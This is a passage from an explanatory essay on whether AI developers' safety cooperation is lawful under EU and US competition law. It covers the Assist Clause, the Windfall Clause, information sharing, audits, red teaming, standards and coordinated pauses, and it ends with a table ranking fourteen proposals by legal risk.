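A promise that one company makes on its own is not an agreement, so OpenAI could publish its Charter without breaching Article 101. The position would be less clear if Anthropic and Google published the same promise a month later. Each might have decided independently, and European law allows a company to adapt intelligently to what its competitors do. But a regulator could see the three announcements as a way of reaching a common understanding, much as the Commission provisionally saw the shipping lines' price announcements. If the companies had reached an understanding that restricted competition, they would be in breach immediately, even if AGI was still far off. The same understanding would carry serious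 legal risk in the United States, where agreements between rivals to restrict output are usually per se illegal.

Hua and Belfield therefore advise OpenAI not to contact competitors to persuade them to adopt the clause. This protects OpenAI legally but makes the clause much less useful, because OpenAI's promise can end a race only if another company is winning. If OpenAI is ahead, its competitors have made no such promise, so it has as much reason as before to cut corners to stay ahead.

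The vague trigger may help OpenAI legally. Public announcements become suspect when they reduce uncertainty about what a competitor will do, and rivals can't learn much from this promise because OpenAI decides when it applies. A precise trigger with an independent judge would make the promise more believable, but for the same reason it would make matching promises look more like an agreement.

### Keeping the promise

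A company could keep its promise without any contact with the leading project, which Hua and Belfield call the Leader. It could slow its research, put researchers on leave or move them to safety work. If it acts alone, Article 101 does not apply, but it could breach the rules merely by telling the Leader when or how it will slow down.

That restriction matters because a race depends on what each company believes about the others. If the Leader does not know that its closest rival has stopped, it will keep hurrying. The company would also have kept only half of OpenAI's promise, because it would not have assisted anyone. OpenAI expected to work out the specifics in agreements, and an agreement brings the company back within the scope of Article 101.

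The company could assist the Leader by lending it researchers, setting up a joint venture with it or merging with it. A merger might also need approval under separate rules. Hua and Belfield concentrate on joint research, which European law generally encourages. They see a risk that the joint research would breach Article 101(1), partly because the Leader would probably have a strong market position and partly because the purpose of the cooperation is to slow innovation.

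The Commission could treat the original understanding and the later joint research as one "single and continuous infringement" if both were part of a common plan. Each company could then be liable for what the others did under the plan while that company took part. The five-year time limit for imposing a fine would start only when the whole infringement ended. An understanding reached in 2018 and carried out in 2028 could lead to a fine covering ten years. To reduce this risk, Hua and Belfield recommend that each company decide for itself how to carry out its promise, without discussing the rules with the others.

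### The exemption for joint research

Joint research can qualify for a block exemption, which covers a whole category of agreements so that companies don't have to justify each one separately. Hua and Belfield used the version that the Commission adopted in 2010, in which the rules depended on whether the research would improve existing products or create something for which there had been no demand before.

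For existing products, the companies' combined market share could not exceed 25 percent. Hua and Belfield thought the Leader might well be too large to qualify, because a company about to build transformative AI would probably also have a strong position in the technology that came before it.

An agreement to develop an entirely new product could qualify regardless of the companies' market shares. The exemption lasted through the research and for seven years after the product first went on sale. But the companies could not use the agreement to limit output or sales, to restrict each other's research in unrelated fields, or to eliminate competition in innovation. Hua and Belfield could not tell which rules would apply, because nobody knew whether AGI would arrive suddenly or through gradual improvement. The leading developers now sell successive versions of the systems they hope to turn into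 AGI, which makes the 25 percent limit harder to avoid.

A new exemption replaced the 2010 one on 1 July 2023. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new block exemption regulation and horizontal guidelines on research development agreements*, it keeps the 25 percent limit, changes how companies calculate their shares and runs until 30 June 2035. Companies apply the limit when they make the agreement, as Taylor Wessing's *New block exemption regulation for research and development agreements* (2023) explains, and can still get seven more years of protection while they jointly exploit the results. Hua and Belfield's analysis of the limit therefore still holds.

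Under the recitals, or introductory reasons, of the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023), the market-share limit does not apply where the companies do not compete in products that the research could improve or replace. One example is research that is not closely related to a specific product, which might cover some basic work on AI safety. However, companies generally have to give each other full access to the final results, for both further research and commercial use. If a helper joined the Leader's main project, the Leader might have to let the helper use the resulting technology. That would be strange if they had cooperated to reduce the number of companies rushing to build a dangerous system.

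An agreement outside the exemption is not automatically unlawful, but the Commission must examine it individually. Hua and Belfield expect the main concern to be whether two companies that could each have succeeded alone have stopped competing. The danger is greatest if they start cooperating when the product is nearly ready and no strong competitor remains. A combined share above roughly 40 to 50 percent of an existing market would also start to cause concern. The suggested trigger for the Assist Clause would bring companies together within two years of expected success, which is close to the worst time. If the helper is too far behind to have succeeded alone, the cooperation removes little competition, but the helper was probably putting little pressure on the Leader to begin with.

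### Why a safer race is harder to defend

The last of the four conditions for an individual exemption is that the agreement must not eliminate competition. Hua and Belfield call the result a "catch-22", because an agreement that leaves more competitors outside is more likely to be lawful but does less to reduce racing. If every serious competitor joins the Leader, the race ends, but the agreement probably fails this condition.

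The race model by Armstrong and colleagues can give a rough idea of the stakes. Suppose five developers are racing, none knows its own capability or any other's, enmity is 1, and μ is 1.5. Developers then drop out one by one to assist the Leader. The calculation ignores any boost the Leader gets from their help.

| Developers still racing | Winner's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
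| 5 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 4 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 0% |

The first withdrawal lowers the risk by only 7.5 percentage points, while the last two lower it by 25 points each. A competition authority might accept the withdrawal of one developer out of five, but it would be much more reluctant to let the last two developers join forces, even though that is one of the most valuable steps in this model. Going from five developers to three lowers the risk by 20 points, out of 70 for going down to one, so a compromise halfway along may bring much less than half of the safety benefit. These figures depend on the model's assumptions.

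Hua and Belfield recommend a compromise in which enough companies cooperate to "significantly dampen" the race while some competition remains. They expect some to remain anyway, because some companies will ignore the Assist Clause. To satisfy competition law, those companies must be strong enough to compete with the Leader. But they are the worst companies to leave in the race for safety, since a developer that refuses to step aside for a careful rival may also be less careful itself. The Leader would still have to decide how much testing it could do without letting those companies overtake it.

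### Proving that the race does harm

To win an exemption, the companies would have to show that cooperation made AI safer than it would otherwise have been. The Commission's guidelines on joint research give an example of an argument that works, in which two engineering firms pool their research on a car component and the improved part reduces fuel consumption. Anyone can measure the difference by testing the old and new parts.

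Developers who ended a race could not make such a comparison. They would have to estimate how dangerous the AI would have been if they had kept competing, but that AI would not exist. If no accident followed their agreement, cooperation might have prevented one, or there might never have been much danger. They would also have to start gathering evidence before the agreement took effect, when nobody had yet built AGI, with or without a race.

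Proof that companies spend less on safety when they race each other would help their case. They would still have to show that the cuts made the product more dangerous, and that competition had not improved safety in some other way, such as by rewarding the company with the most reliable system. Executives' warnings would count for less than independent evidence, because a company also saves money when it is allowed to stop competing.

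Even with good evidence that the race was dangerous, the companies would have to explain why a milder measure would not have been enough. Hua and Belfield suggest that an authority might prefer more monitoring or auditing to an agreement under which a competitor leaves the race. The companies would then also need to prove that inspections could not have made the race safe.

Hua and Belfield propose getting around the problem by relying on ordinary economic benefits. If the Leader and the helper have different skills, they may be able to develop AI more cheaply together, and documenting the savings might persuade the Commission. But the companies would then be defending a plan to calm the race by showing that it made development more efficient. Unless they spent the savings on safety, the Leader might reach AGI sooner and with less time to prepare.

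### What the remedies cost

Most of the measures Hua and Belfield recommend reduce the legal risk by weakening the Assist Clause. The safest course is for each company to adopt the clause and carry it out on its own. But companies that are not allowed to seek assurances from each other cannot be confident that the others will match their restraint. In the payoff table used by Askell and colleagues, trust therefore stays low and a careful company is exposed. Nobody outside the company could easily enforce the promise either, and OpenAI was able to leave it out of its new principles without asking anyone.

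Early cooperation removes less competition because neither company is close to a finished product. But the companies must choose a Leader before they know who will lead, and judge a project's commitment to safety before it has faced much pressure to cut corners. A company that joins the wrong project might strengthen a careless developer.

If unilateral action is impossible, Hua and Belfield would rather see the helper move its researchers into a related field such as AI safety than shut down its development work and dismiss them. This remedy has the best balance of costs and benefits. Safety research could reduce the danger directly, and the helper would remain able to compete. But the Leader would have less reason to relax if it knew its rival could return to the race within months than if the rival had closed. How much the Leader relaxed would depend on how quickly the helper could catch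 up.

### Giving away part of the prize

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a commitment that would let all AI developers keep competing. Companies would sign a binding promise to donate a large part of their profits if those profits ever became unprecedented. The paper suggested a threshold of about 1 percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The money would go to an independent body, which might use it to reduce poverty or help people who had lost their jobs to AI.

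The proposed levy works like an income tax, with a higher rate on each successive slice of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they assume that gross world product will be $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars:

| Slice of profit, as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profit in this slice | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
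| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would owe $488.12 billion, a little under 10 percent of its profit. No technology company had come near this level of profit when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote. Apple would have owed nothing, because its 2018 profit was about 0.06 percent of gross world product.

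The clause is meant to be cheap to sign because such profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of reaching this level by 2060 and would then owe the same amount every year forever. They discount future payments by 10 percent a year, multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay, and get an expected cost of about $649 million in present value. The largest corporate donor of 2015 gave about $414 million. The more usual discounting method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives nearly $1.1 billion. That is still small for a leading technology company, but the cost rises as success becomes more likely. At a 20 percent chance, their formula gives about $13 billion, which is why they called the project time-sensitive.

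The low initial cost also matters under American corporate law, which requires directors to act in the company's interests. A shorter paper also called *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) compares the commitment to stock options. Investors valued Facebook at only $100 million in 2005, and later that year the company gave Mark Zuckerberg options from which he eventually made more than $5.3 billion before tax. Courts judge such a decision by what the directors could reasonably expect when they made it, which should also protect directors who sign a Windfall Clause early. They could argue that signing would improve the company's standing with customers, staff and governments.

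O'Keefe and colleagues were mainly concerned with unemployment, inequality and political stability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examined whether the clause could also make a race safer. If the winner must share its profits, winning is worth less, so developers have less to gain by cutting corners. In the paper's model, companies would often benefit from joining, and would join more often when the competition was more dangerous. They would rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities.

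### An agreement to sign

A company that signs a Windfall Clause makes a contract with the body that will receive the money. Hua and Belfield conclude that Article 101 would not apply if that body, for example a charitable trust, does not sell goods or services. The contract would not be an agreement between undertakings, and the company could still decide on its prices, research and release dates.

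The difficulty begins if companies want to know that their competitors will sign too. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised that investors might prefer a company that could keep all its profits, leaving the more generous company short of money for research. Competitors might therefore agree that they will all sign, which Hua and Belfield call an "agreement to agree". Even an informal one would be an agreement between undertakings, and the Commission could ask whether it led them to produce less.

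A badly designed levy could have that effect. Suppose a company owed nothing until its profit reached 1 percent of gross world product, but then owed 20 percent of its entire profit. With gross world product at $268 trillion, the threshold would be $2.68 trillion. A company that earned slightly more would owe about $536 billion, and would have to earn more than $3.35 trillion to be better off than just below the threshold. The company might sell less to stay under the threshold. If several competitors had agreed to such terms, the result could resemble a limit on output.

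The levy proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues has no such jump. A company that crosses the 1 percent threshold owes 20 cents of each additional dollar, so it always gains by earning more. Hua and Belfield suggest that a company might still be reluctant to reach the threshold, because it wants to avoid political attention or fears that investors would move to competitors that had not signed.

Even so, they consider the legal risk low. An agreement to sign probably would not count as a restriction by object, because the companies are only agreeing to give away money. The Commission would therefore have to prove that the agreement was likely to reduce competition, and it would struggle to find convincing evidence of how companies might behave at profit levels none has reached. The burden of proof, which makes the Assist Clause so hard to defend, would favour the companies here.

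Hua and Belfield would lower the risk further by keeping the tiered rates and having each company write a duty to honour the clause into its articles of association, the rules that bind its directors. Good publicity could also make companies proud to reach the threshold. These measures do little to reduce the clause's effectiveness. Hua and Belfield's main recommendation, that companies avoid any agreement to sign, could reduce it much more, because some companies may refuse to go first. They leave open whether enough companies would sign without assurances.

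One solution to the investor problem could create a separate legal risk. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that companies donate shares instead of cash and give new investors first claim on profits. But a fund that held voting shares in several competing developers might be able to coordinate them. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend donating non-voting shares, while Hua and Belfield propose limiting the fund's powers or creating a separate fund for each company.

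Safety and competition still conflict to some extent. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that if the clause did weaken the incentive to innovate, this might be acceptable, because some innovation harms people who have no say in it. A weaker incentive would help anyone trying to slow a race, but in a competition case it would be the evidence against an agreement to sign the clause.

No developer was publicly known to have adopted a Windfall Clause by December 2026, although OpenAI helped fund the 2020 report. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's "capped-profit" structure as one precedent from within the AI industry. It limited what investors could earn, and OpenAI said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the cap was partly meant to remove the temptation to release something catastrophically dangerous for profit. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that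 OpenAI has since restructured into a for-profit company and dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement. In his 2026 principles, Altman still calls for widely shared prosperity and suggests that governments may need to consider new economic models, but he mentions neither a cap nor a levy on profits. Legal work on the clause has also slowed. *England & Wales & Windfalls* was part of a planned study of whether the clause would hold up in seven common-law jurisdictions, but its author shelved the project in 2023.

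## Sharing information, inspecting each other and setting standards

The twelve other proposals that Hua and Belfield examined would let developers keep racing and keep their profits. Under most of them, a developer would tell its rivals more about its work or let somebody check it, and under the rest, developers would follow a common standard. Many of the ideas come from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), which grew out of an April 2019 workshop and had dozens of contributors, including Askell, Belfield, Leung and O'Keefe. The paper observed that AI companies had published many ethical principles but that outsiders could not tell whether the companies followed them. It urged developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that somebody could test against evidence. It aimed to help answer, among other questions, how a developer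 could know that its competitors were not cutting corners.

### What makes information risky

European competition authorities worry that rivals who exchange competitively sensitive information may use it to coordinate, or to check that everyone is keeping to a secret deal. They also worry that companies outside the exchange may fall behind because they know less, as HSF Kramer's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* (2023) explains. Sensitive information includes prices, costs, sales, customers, product plans and research programmes.

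Suppose one leading developer tells another that it will start training its next model in March on 100,000 chips. This is among the riskiest kinds of information to share, because it is recent, not public, and about a single company's future plans. The second developer can use it to estimate the first one's costs and release date. Hua and Belfield add that an exchange must cover enough of the market to matter, as one between two leading developers would. By contrast, if a research institute published the average number of safety tests that twenty developers ran two years ago, nobody could use that figure to predict what any one of them will do.

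The second kind of information is of little use to a developer that wants to know whether its closest rival is being careful today. Hua and Belfield recognise that safety monitoring needs recent facts about individual companies, above all the leading ones. The age of the information might help a little, because the European Commission has generally regarded facts more than a year old as historic, and Hua and Belfield expect information about AI to lose its commercial value even faster. But according to Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements*, the 2023 guidelines set no age at which information automatically becomes safe to share.

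A company can also break the rules just by receiving information from a competitor. The European Commission counts a one-way disclosure as an exchange, and presumes that a company that takes part and stays in the market will use what it has learned, unless the company proves otherwise.

European judges have become stricter since Hua and Belfield wrote. Between 2002 and 2013, fourteen banks in Portugal told each other every month how much they were lending and how they planned to change their margins on loans. The Portuguese competition authority fined them €225 million without alleging that they had fixed prices or divided up customers. The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in July 2024 that an exchange of information can be a restriction by object even when it is not part of a wider cartel. According to the Court's press release, *The exchange of information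 over a period of more than ten years* (2024), this applies when the information is confidential and may reveal a competitor's future conduct. The Court left the Portuguese judges to decide whether the banks had exchanged such information. Two developers who swapped release plans could face the same accusation, even if neither promised to change anything.

In late 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, leaving American companies with less official guidance. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes the result in mid-2026. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw that probably affects other companies' models may want to call a colleague at a rival that afternoon. The company's lawyers cannot approve such calls in advance as a group because each call has to be judged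 on its own facts, and a busy researcher may not bother to ask.

### Inspections, attacks and accidents

A developer can find out most directly whether a rival is careful by inspecting it. Few people outside the leading developers have the skill to judge such work, and a developer would probably trust its own engineers' findings. But the inspectors might see the rival's test results, its research plans and the inner workings of its unreleased systems. Hua and Belfield think the gain in safety could count as a benefit under Article 101(3). The inspections would be more likely to fail the condition that every restriction must be indispensable, because a research institute could carry them out instead. It would therefore be legally riskier for developers to borrow inspectors from each other, as the nuclear operators' institute INPO does, than to use a research institute.

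Red teaming is a structured attempt to find a system's faults by thinking like an attacker. Brundage and colleagues point out that people who did not build a system may find this easier than its builders, and that few AI developers had the right experts. A team drawn from several companies would spread the cost and let smaller developers use its skills. Felstead adds that joint testing can expose blind spots particular to one lab. But it could also create a shared blind spot. Brundage and colleagues warn that a shared team might use the same methods everywhere and give everyone a false sense of security. The legal risk depends on what the team sees. Rivals learn little about anyone's business when team members publish a new method of attack, but a great deal when the members spend a week with an unreleased model.

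In incident sharing, companies tell each other about cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Reporting an accident embarrasses the company and mainly helps others, so each company would prefer to learn from others' reports without filing its own. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a neutral organisation collect reports under confidentiality agreements, remove the names and put the results in a database, where researchers could look for patterns. This would also reduce the legal risk, since the reports would concern past events at unnamed companies. Readers might still be able to identify a company, though, if only three or four could have built the system in question.

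Accounting for computing power means recording in detail how much a project used. An auditor with these records could notice that a company owned far more computing power than its declared projects needed, and ask how it used the rest. In 2020 developers had no common way to measure this use, because calculations differ in numerical precision and in the demands they place on chips, and a project may build on a model the company already trained. Brundage and colleagues therefore asked only that one or more labs try a thorough count on a single project and report how it went.

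Computing power is also one of a developer's largest costs, and Hua and Belfield consider data about it more sensitive than the other kinds of monitoring data. If rivals enforced a limit on computing power themselves, they would therefore be exchanging some of the information that is riskiest to share.

### GPT-2 and the problem of advance notice

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It had built four versions but released only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or flood social media with abuse. It then released the others one at a time:

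| Month in 2019 | Size of the version released, in parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

OpenAI used the nine months to look for signs of misuse, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Its researchers watched online forums where they expected misuse to appear and found people discussing it but few cases of it. They acknowledged that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. OpenAI also gave four universities and research centres early access to study the larger versions of the model. These partners could not use the model commercially, had to report to OpenAI every four weeks, and had to send OpenAI any paper for a safety review 30 days before submitting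 it for publication.

OpenAI made this decision alone, so it raised no question of an agreement between competitors. But a company that holds back a model gives society little extra time if another company releases a similar one the next week. Students at two universities soon reproduced GPT-2. One, in Munich, decided not to publish his version after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published theirs in August, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had not known before the announcement whether or when other labs would publish similar systems, and that afterwards it had mostly failed to find out how far attempts to copy GPT-2 had got. They urged AI labs to experiment with ways of communicating with each other, because the effect of one lab's decision to publish often depends on what the others decide.

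A developer could give rivals advance notice of a release, which Hua and Belfield call a "heads-up", so that they could point out a danger it had missed. If OpenAI had privately told Google about GPT-2 in January 2019 and asked whether to wait, Google would have learned of a rival's product before anyone else and could have changed its own plans. If Google had then advised OpenAI to wait and promised to hold back its own model too, the two companies would have had an understanding to delay their products.

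Hua and Belfield consider such a message riskier than inspections or incident reports because it is about the future and the conversation gives rivals an opportunity to agree on a delay. Either could lead the Commission to treat it as a restriction by object. If Google had disagreed and OpenAI had gone ahead, they would not have agreed to delay, but OpenAI would still have disclosed its plans.

Waiting to share information until just before the launch would not necessarily help. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran warns in *Lenders beware CJEU adopts wholistic approach to assessing standalone information exchange*, a note on the Portuguese case, that information can still be confidential if companies share it shortly before publication. The Court of Justice of the European Union defines confidential information as information that not every company in the market already has. A developer could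 tell everyone at once, but malicious users would then learn of the danger at the same time as rival labs. Public announcements also carry some legal risk, because the Commission includes websites and press releases among the ways competitors can exchange information.

The exemption in Article 101(3) offers limited help. Building trust between labs is a large part of the purpose of advance notice, but Hua and Belfield advise companies not to cite that benefit because it is too speculative. The companies would do better to argue that the notice keeps dangerous technology from criminals and terrorists. They would then need evidence that it had made misuse less likely, which OpenAI could not easily have produced even for its own staged release.

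The companies would also have to explain why they needed to talk to each other at all. Hua and Belfield propose that a developer send its unpublished work to a neutral organisation, which would review it against criteria fixed in advance. The developer would get a second opinion without telling a competitor anything, but it still would not know whether the competitor was about to release the same thing, which OpenAI had wanted to know in 2019.

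### Lending staff to a rival

A researcher who spends six months at another lab can see how carefully people there work and help them improve. Hua and Belfield consider this mainly as part of a joint research project. The visitor will probably learn about the host's plans, technology and costs, and may need to reveal some of their own company's secrets to be useful.

European law allows such disclosures as an "ancillary restraint" if the joint project is itself lawful and would be impossible, not just harder, without them. The companies must also disclose as little as possible, for as short a time as possible. For example, if two developers lawfully work together on a way to detect deception by AI systems, a visiting engineer may need to know how the host's model represents information, but not the model's planned release date.

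To keep the two apart, the companies can require the visitor to use the host's information only for the project, seat the visitor with the safety team and away from sales and marketing, and provide training in competition law. Hua and Belfield doubt that this would be enough, because people who work side by side every day talk to each other. They consider it safer for an independent body to send its own staff to each developer and publish a regular "trust report" on how reliable it finds each one.

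### Using an independent third party

For most of these risks, Hua and Belfield propose using an independent third party that can see all the information but pass on very little of it. For example, three developers might each want to know whether the others have tested their models for the ability to help make biological weapons. If they exchanged test records, each would learn how the others' models work. An auditor could instead examine the records and tell the developers only that all three ran the tests properly.

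Brundage and colleagues wanted outside auditors for a different reason, so that nobody would have to take a developer's word about its own safety. They described several possible arrangements. A government-backed body could have the power to punish developers, one government agency could audit another, or private experts could do the work. Developers could also audit themselves and publish some of the results. Brundage and colleagues could not say who should pay. Hua and Belfield think developers may fund an auditor if it operates independently, but an auditor that depends on its clients for money may hesitate to criticise them. Auditors may also depend on developers for access to models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets to examine a model early, so that auditors who report embarrassing results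 do not have to fear that the developer will deny them access to its next model.

Using a third party does not protect rivals from competition law if they pass secrets to each other through it. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, helped run a cartel among makers of organic peroxides, chemicals used to make plastics. In 2008 an EU court confirmed that the consultancy had broken competition law along with the producers, even though it sold no peroxides itself. An auditor who told one developer about another's release date would take a similar risk. Hua and Belfield advise auditors to share sensitive information only after combining figures from several companies or removing anything that identifies a company.

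The European Commission recommends much the same in its 2023 guidelines. Some EU laws let companies share data to avoid repeating the same animal tests. The Commission warns that these companies must still not reveal their business strategies, and suggests that they hire a trustee to collect the data under confidentiality agreements and combine it. Developers who pool the results of safety tests could do the same. Combining the results would make them less useful for safety, however, because a report that four of five developers passed a test would not identify the one that failed.

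The other limit concerns access to certification. If customers come to expect a certificate, a developer that cannot get one may lose business however safe its systems are. If only members of the Partnership on AI, one candidate for the auditor's role, could apply, membership might become necessary for survival, and unreasonably refusing to admit a company could breach Article 101. Hua and Belfield say that the rules for admission must be objective, precise and the same for everyone. An industry body can therefore fail a reckless competitor for breaking a published safety rule, but it cannot exclude that company simply because members distrust it.

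Hua and Belfield accept that rival companies might have to inspect each other when no outsider has the skill to inspect the most advanced systems. The companies would need contracts that allow inspectors to use what they learn only for the inspection, and working arrangements that keep this information from the rest of the inspectors' company.

### Paying people to find faults

Software companies often pay outsiders who report security flaws privately instead of publishing or selling them. Brundage and colleagues proposed similar bounties for bias and safety faults in AI. They thought a company might pay for a report even if it could not fix the problem, because it could still warn its users. But a badly designed scheme could lead people to look for the faults with the largest bounties, which may not be the most dangerous.

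Bounties carry little legal risk because the person who finds the fault is rarely a competitor. A student who reports that a chatbot gives instructions for making a poison reveals no company's business plans. The risk appears only if an engineer at one developer finds a fault in another's system and has to describe private details of their employer's technology to explain it. Even then, Hua and Belfield think an exemption could cover the report if the engineer disclosed no more than was necessary.

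### Common tests, records and hardware

Standards usually help competition because they let customers compare products and let products work together. Hua and Belfield apply this reasoning to three kinds of safety standard. A benchmark combines a dataset with a performance measure, so that anyone can see how well a system does. An audit trail is a record of how people designed, tested and used a system, which investigators can follow after an accident. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer where programs can run without outsiders reading or changing them.

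Brundage and colleagues hoped that enclaves could one day guarantee that a model never left a particular chip, which would make it much harder to steal. In one experiment on an ordinary processor, using an enclave lengthened each round of training from 12.3 to 12.9 minutes and lowered the finished model's accuracy from 92.4 to 90.8 percent. In 2020 the specialised chips that developers used for their largest models did not yet have enclaves. An AI company that develops an enclave with a chipmaker runs little legal risk because the chipmaker is a supplier, but if several AI companies then agree on how to use it, they are setting a standard among competitors.

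Setting a standard can hurt competition if companies use the meetings to exchange secrets or write the standard to suit their own technology. Benchmarks also influence what researchers work on, so their designers have some power over the field's direction. Hua and Belfield note that Chinese universities and companies created a benchmark called AIBench, reportedly as a counterweight to the largely American MLPerf.

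A standard that competes with several other voluntary ones will normally fall outside Article 101(1). A standard that is likely to dominate the market can also fall outside it, on much the same conditions as a sustainability standard, including open participation, fair access and freedom to use alternatives. The process for setting the standard must also be transparent, with fair voting rules.

Hua and Belfield thought that a standard from the Partnership on AI would probably dominate, and that its main weakness would be an unclear procedure with no formal vote.

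Companies could not justify an audit-trail standard that required a particular company's software when a rival product worked equally well, because the rival would lose customers and nobody would be safer. Limits on participation are easier to defend. In 1987 the Commission accepted that X/Open, a group of computer makers developing common software standards, did not have to admit every willing company, because admitting them all would have made the group unmanageable. An AI standards group could similarly require members to have technical expertise, as long as it kept everyone else informed and consulted them.

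### When a safety standard excludes a rival

Two American cases show how companies can turn a safety standard against a competitor. In the first, Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating buildings. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and makers of competing burners, tested such products and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. It twice refused to approve Radiant Burners' product, and the utilities then refused to supply gas to anyone who used it. Radiant Burners claimed that its burner was safer and more efficient than some that had passed, that the tests were not objective, and that its competitors had influenced the result.

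Lower courts dismissed the lawsuit, but the Supreme Court revived it in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). The Court held that if the company could prove there was an agreement to refuse gas to users of unapproved burners, that agreement would be illegal even if it ruined only one small manufacturer. The Court did not decide whether the burner was any good. An AI safety certificate would create a similar legal risk if the leading developers controlled the tests and the cloud companies that rent out computing power agreed not to run any model that failed.

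In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies had packed a vote to keep a rival product out of an electrical code. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the code, which many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 the association was due to vote on whether to approve plastic pipes for wiring, which had usually run through steel pipes. The steel companies said that burning plastic might give off poisonous fumes. They also recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and paid more than $100,000 for their fees and expenses. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

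A maker of plastic pipes sued Allied Tube, the largest producer of steel ones, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, which was tripled by law. Allied Tube argued that it had only been trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law permits. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, saying that the company was free to present accurate scientific evidence about the fumes, but not to fill a private standards body with voters who shared its financial interest. Allied Tube had broken none of that body's rules, so developers cannot assume that a properly conducted vote will protect them. They would be safer if academics, customers and smaller companies could outvote them.

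### Agreeing on what to publish

Publication norms are standards for deciding whether research or a model is too dangerous to release. Hua and Belfield see little legal risk in the mild versions, such as a guide that helps researchers assess their own work or a group of experts who give advice. A journal or conference that sets its own policy is acting alone, so the policy probably falls outside Article 101. The risk rises sharply if developers agree that nobody may publish a certain kind of research, or that nobody may release a model until an industry body approves it. Such an agreement could count as limiting output, which would make it a restriction by object.

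Strict norms are also easy to abuse, because nobody can say exactly where dangerous research begins. An established developer might persuade the others, perhaps sincerely, that the techniques its newest competitor relies on are too dangerous to publish.

Developers who wanted an exemption would have to show that a milder rule would not have worked. They could often remove the most dangerous details from a paper and publish the rest, or give the full version only to people they trust. OpenAI did something similar when it shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with four partners. But such arrangements can fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service, and somebody leaked the model itself 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). If such leaks are common, developers have a stronger case for withholding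 some work completely. They would still have to show that the safety gain outweighed what customers lost. Hua and Belfield think this is harder to show than for a standard on the battery life of fire alarms, which anybody can measure.

### The fourteen proposals by legal risk

Hua and Belfield's analysis supports roughly the following order for their fourteen proposals, from riskiest to safest, though they do not rank them themselves. The ratings assume that developers do not apply the remedy.

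| Proposal | Legal risk | Main concern | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist Clause | High | Rivals agree to stop competing | Each company adopts it and carries it out alone |
| Advance notice of a release | High | Reveals future plans and invites an agreement to delay | A neutral body reviews the work against fixed criteria |
| Publication and release norms | High if they forbid release, low if they only advise | Limits output, and established companies can abuse it | Voluntary guidance; redacted or restricted publication |
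| Accounting for computing power | Fairly high | Reveals a major cost | An independent body collects the figures |
| Mutual inspection | Fairly high | Reveals research plans and technology | An independent inspector |
| Staff exchanges | Fairly high | Visitors learn and reveal more than they need to | Strict separation, or visits by a third party's staff |
| Joint red teaming | Medium | Testers see a rival's unreleased systems | An independent team |
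| Incident sharing | Medium | Reports may expose private technology | A neutral body removes identifying details |
| Windfall Clause | Low | An agreement to sign might discourage growth | Each company signs alone; rates rise in steps |
| Common benchmarks | Low | Could exclude competitors | Open process, voluntary use and fair access |
| Common audit trails | Low | Could favour one company's software | The same as for benchmarks |
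| Secure enclaves | Low | Becomes a standard if AI companies agree on it | Work with chipmakers; otherwise the same as for benchmarks |
| Outside auditors | Low | Could pass on secrets or shut companies out | Independence, confidentiality and open access |
| Bounties for safety faults | Low | A competitor may reveal its own technology in a report | Disclose only what explains the fault |

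## Agreements to delay or pause development

In a coordinated pause, several developers stop or delay some of their AI work together. Hua and Belfield did not include a plain agreement to slow down among their fourteen proposals. A pause is the hardest kind of cooperation to reconcile with competition law, because its benefit comes from the same delay that keeps better products from customers. By contrast, developers can remove company names from an accident database and still learn from it. Felstead cites a finding by METR, an institute that evaluates AI systems, that the length of the software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a joint delay of six months would postpone a nearly threefold increase in task length. The public would have that extra time to prepare for the more capable systems, but subscribers would have to wait to use them.

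A slower pace of development might also protect the public more than anything else developers could agree on. In Gan's simulation, a shared limit on pace cut the risk of catastrophe far more than a rule on safety spending did.

### Could anyone slow down?

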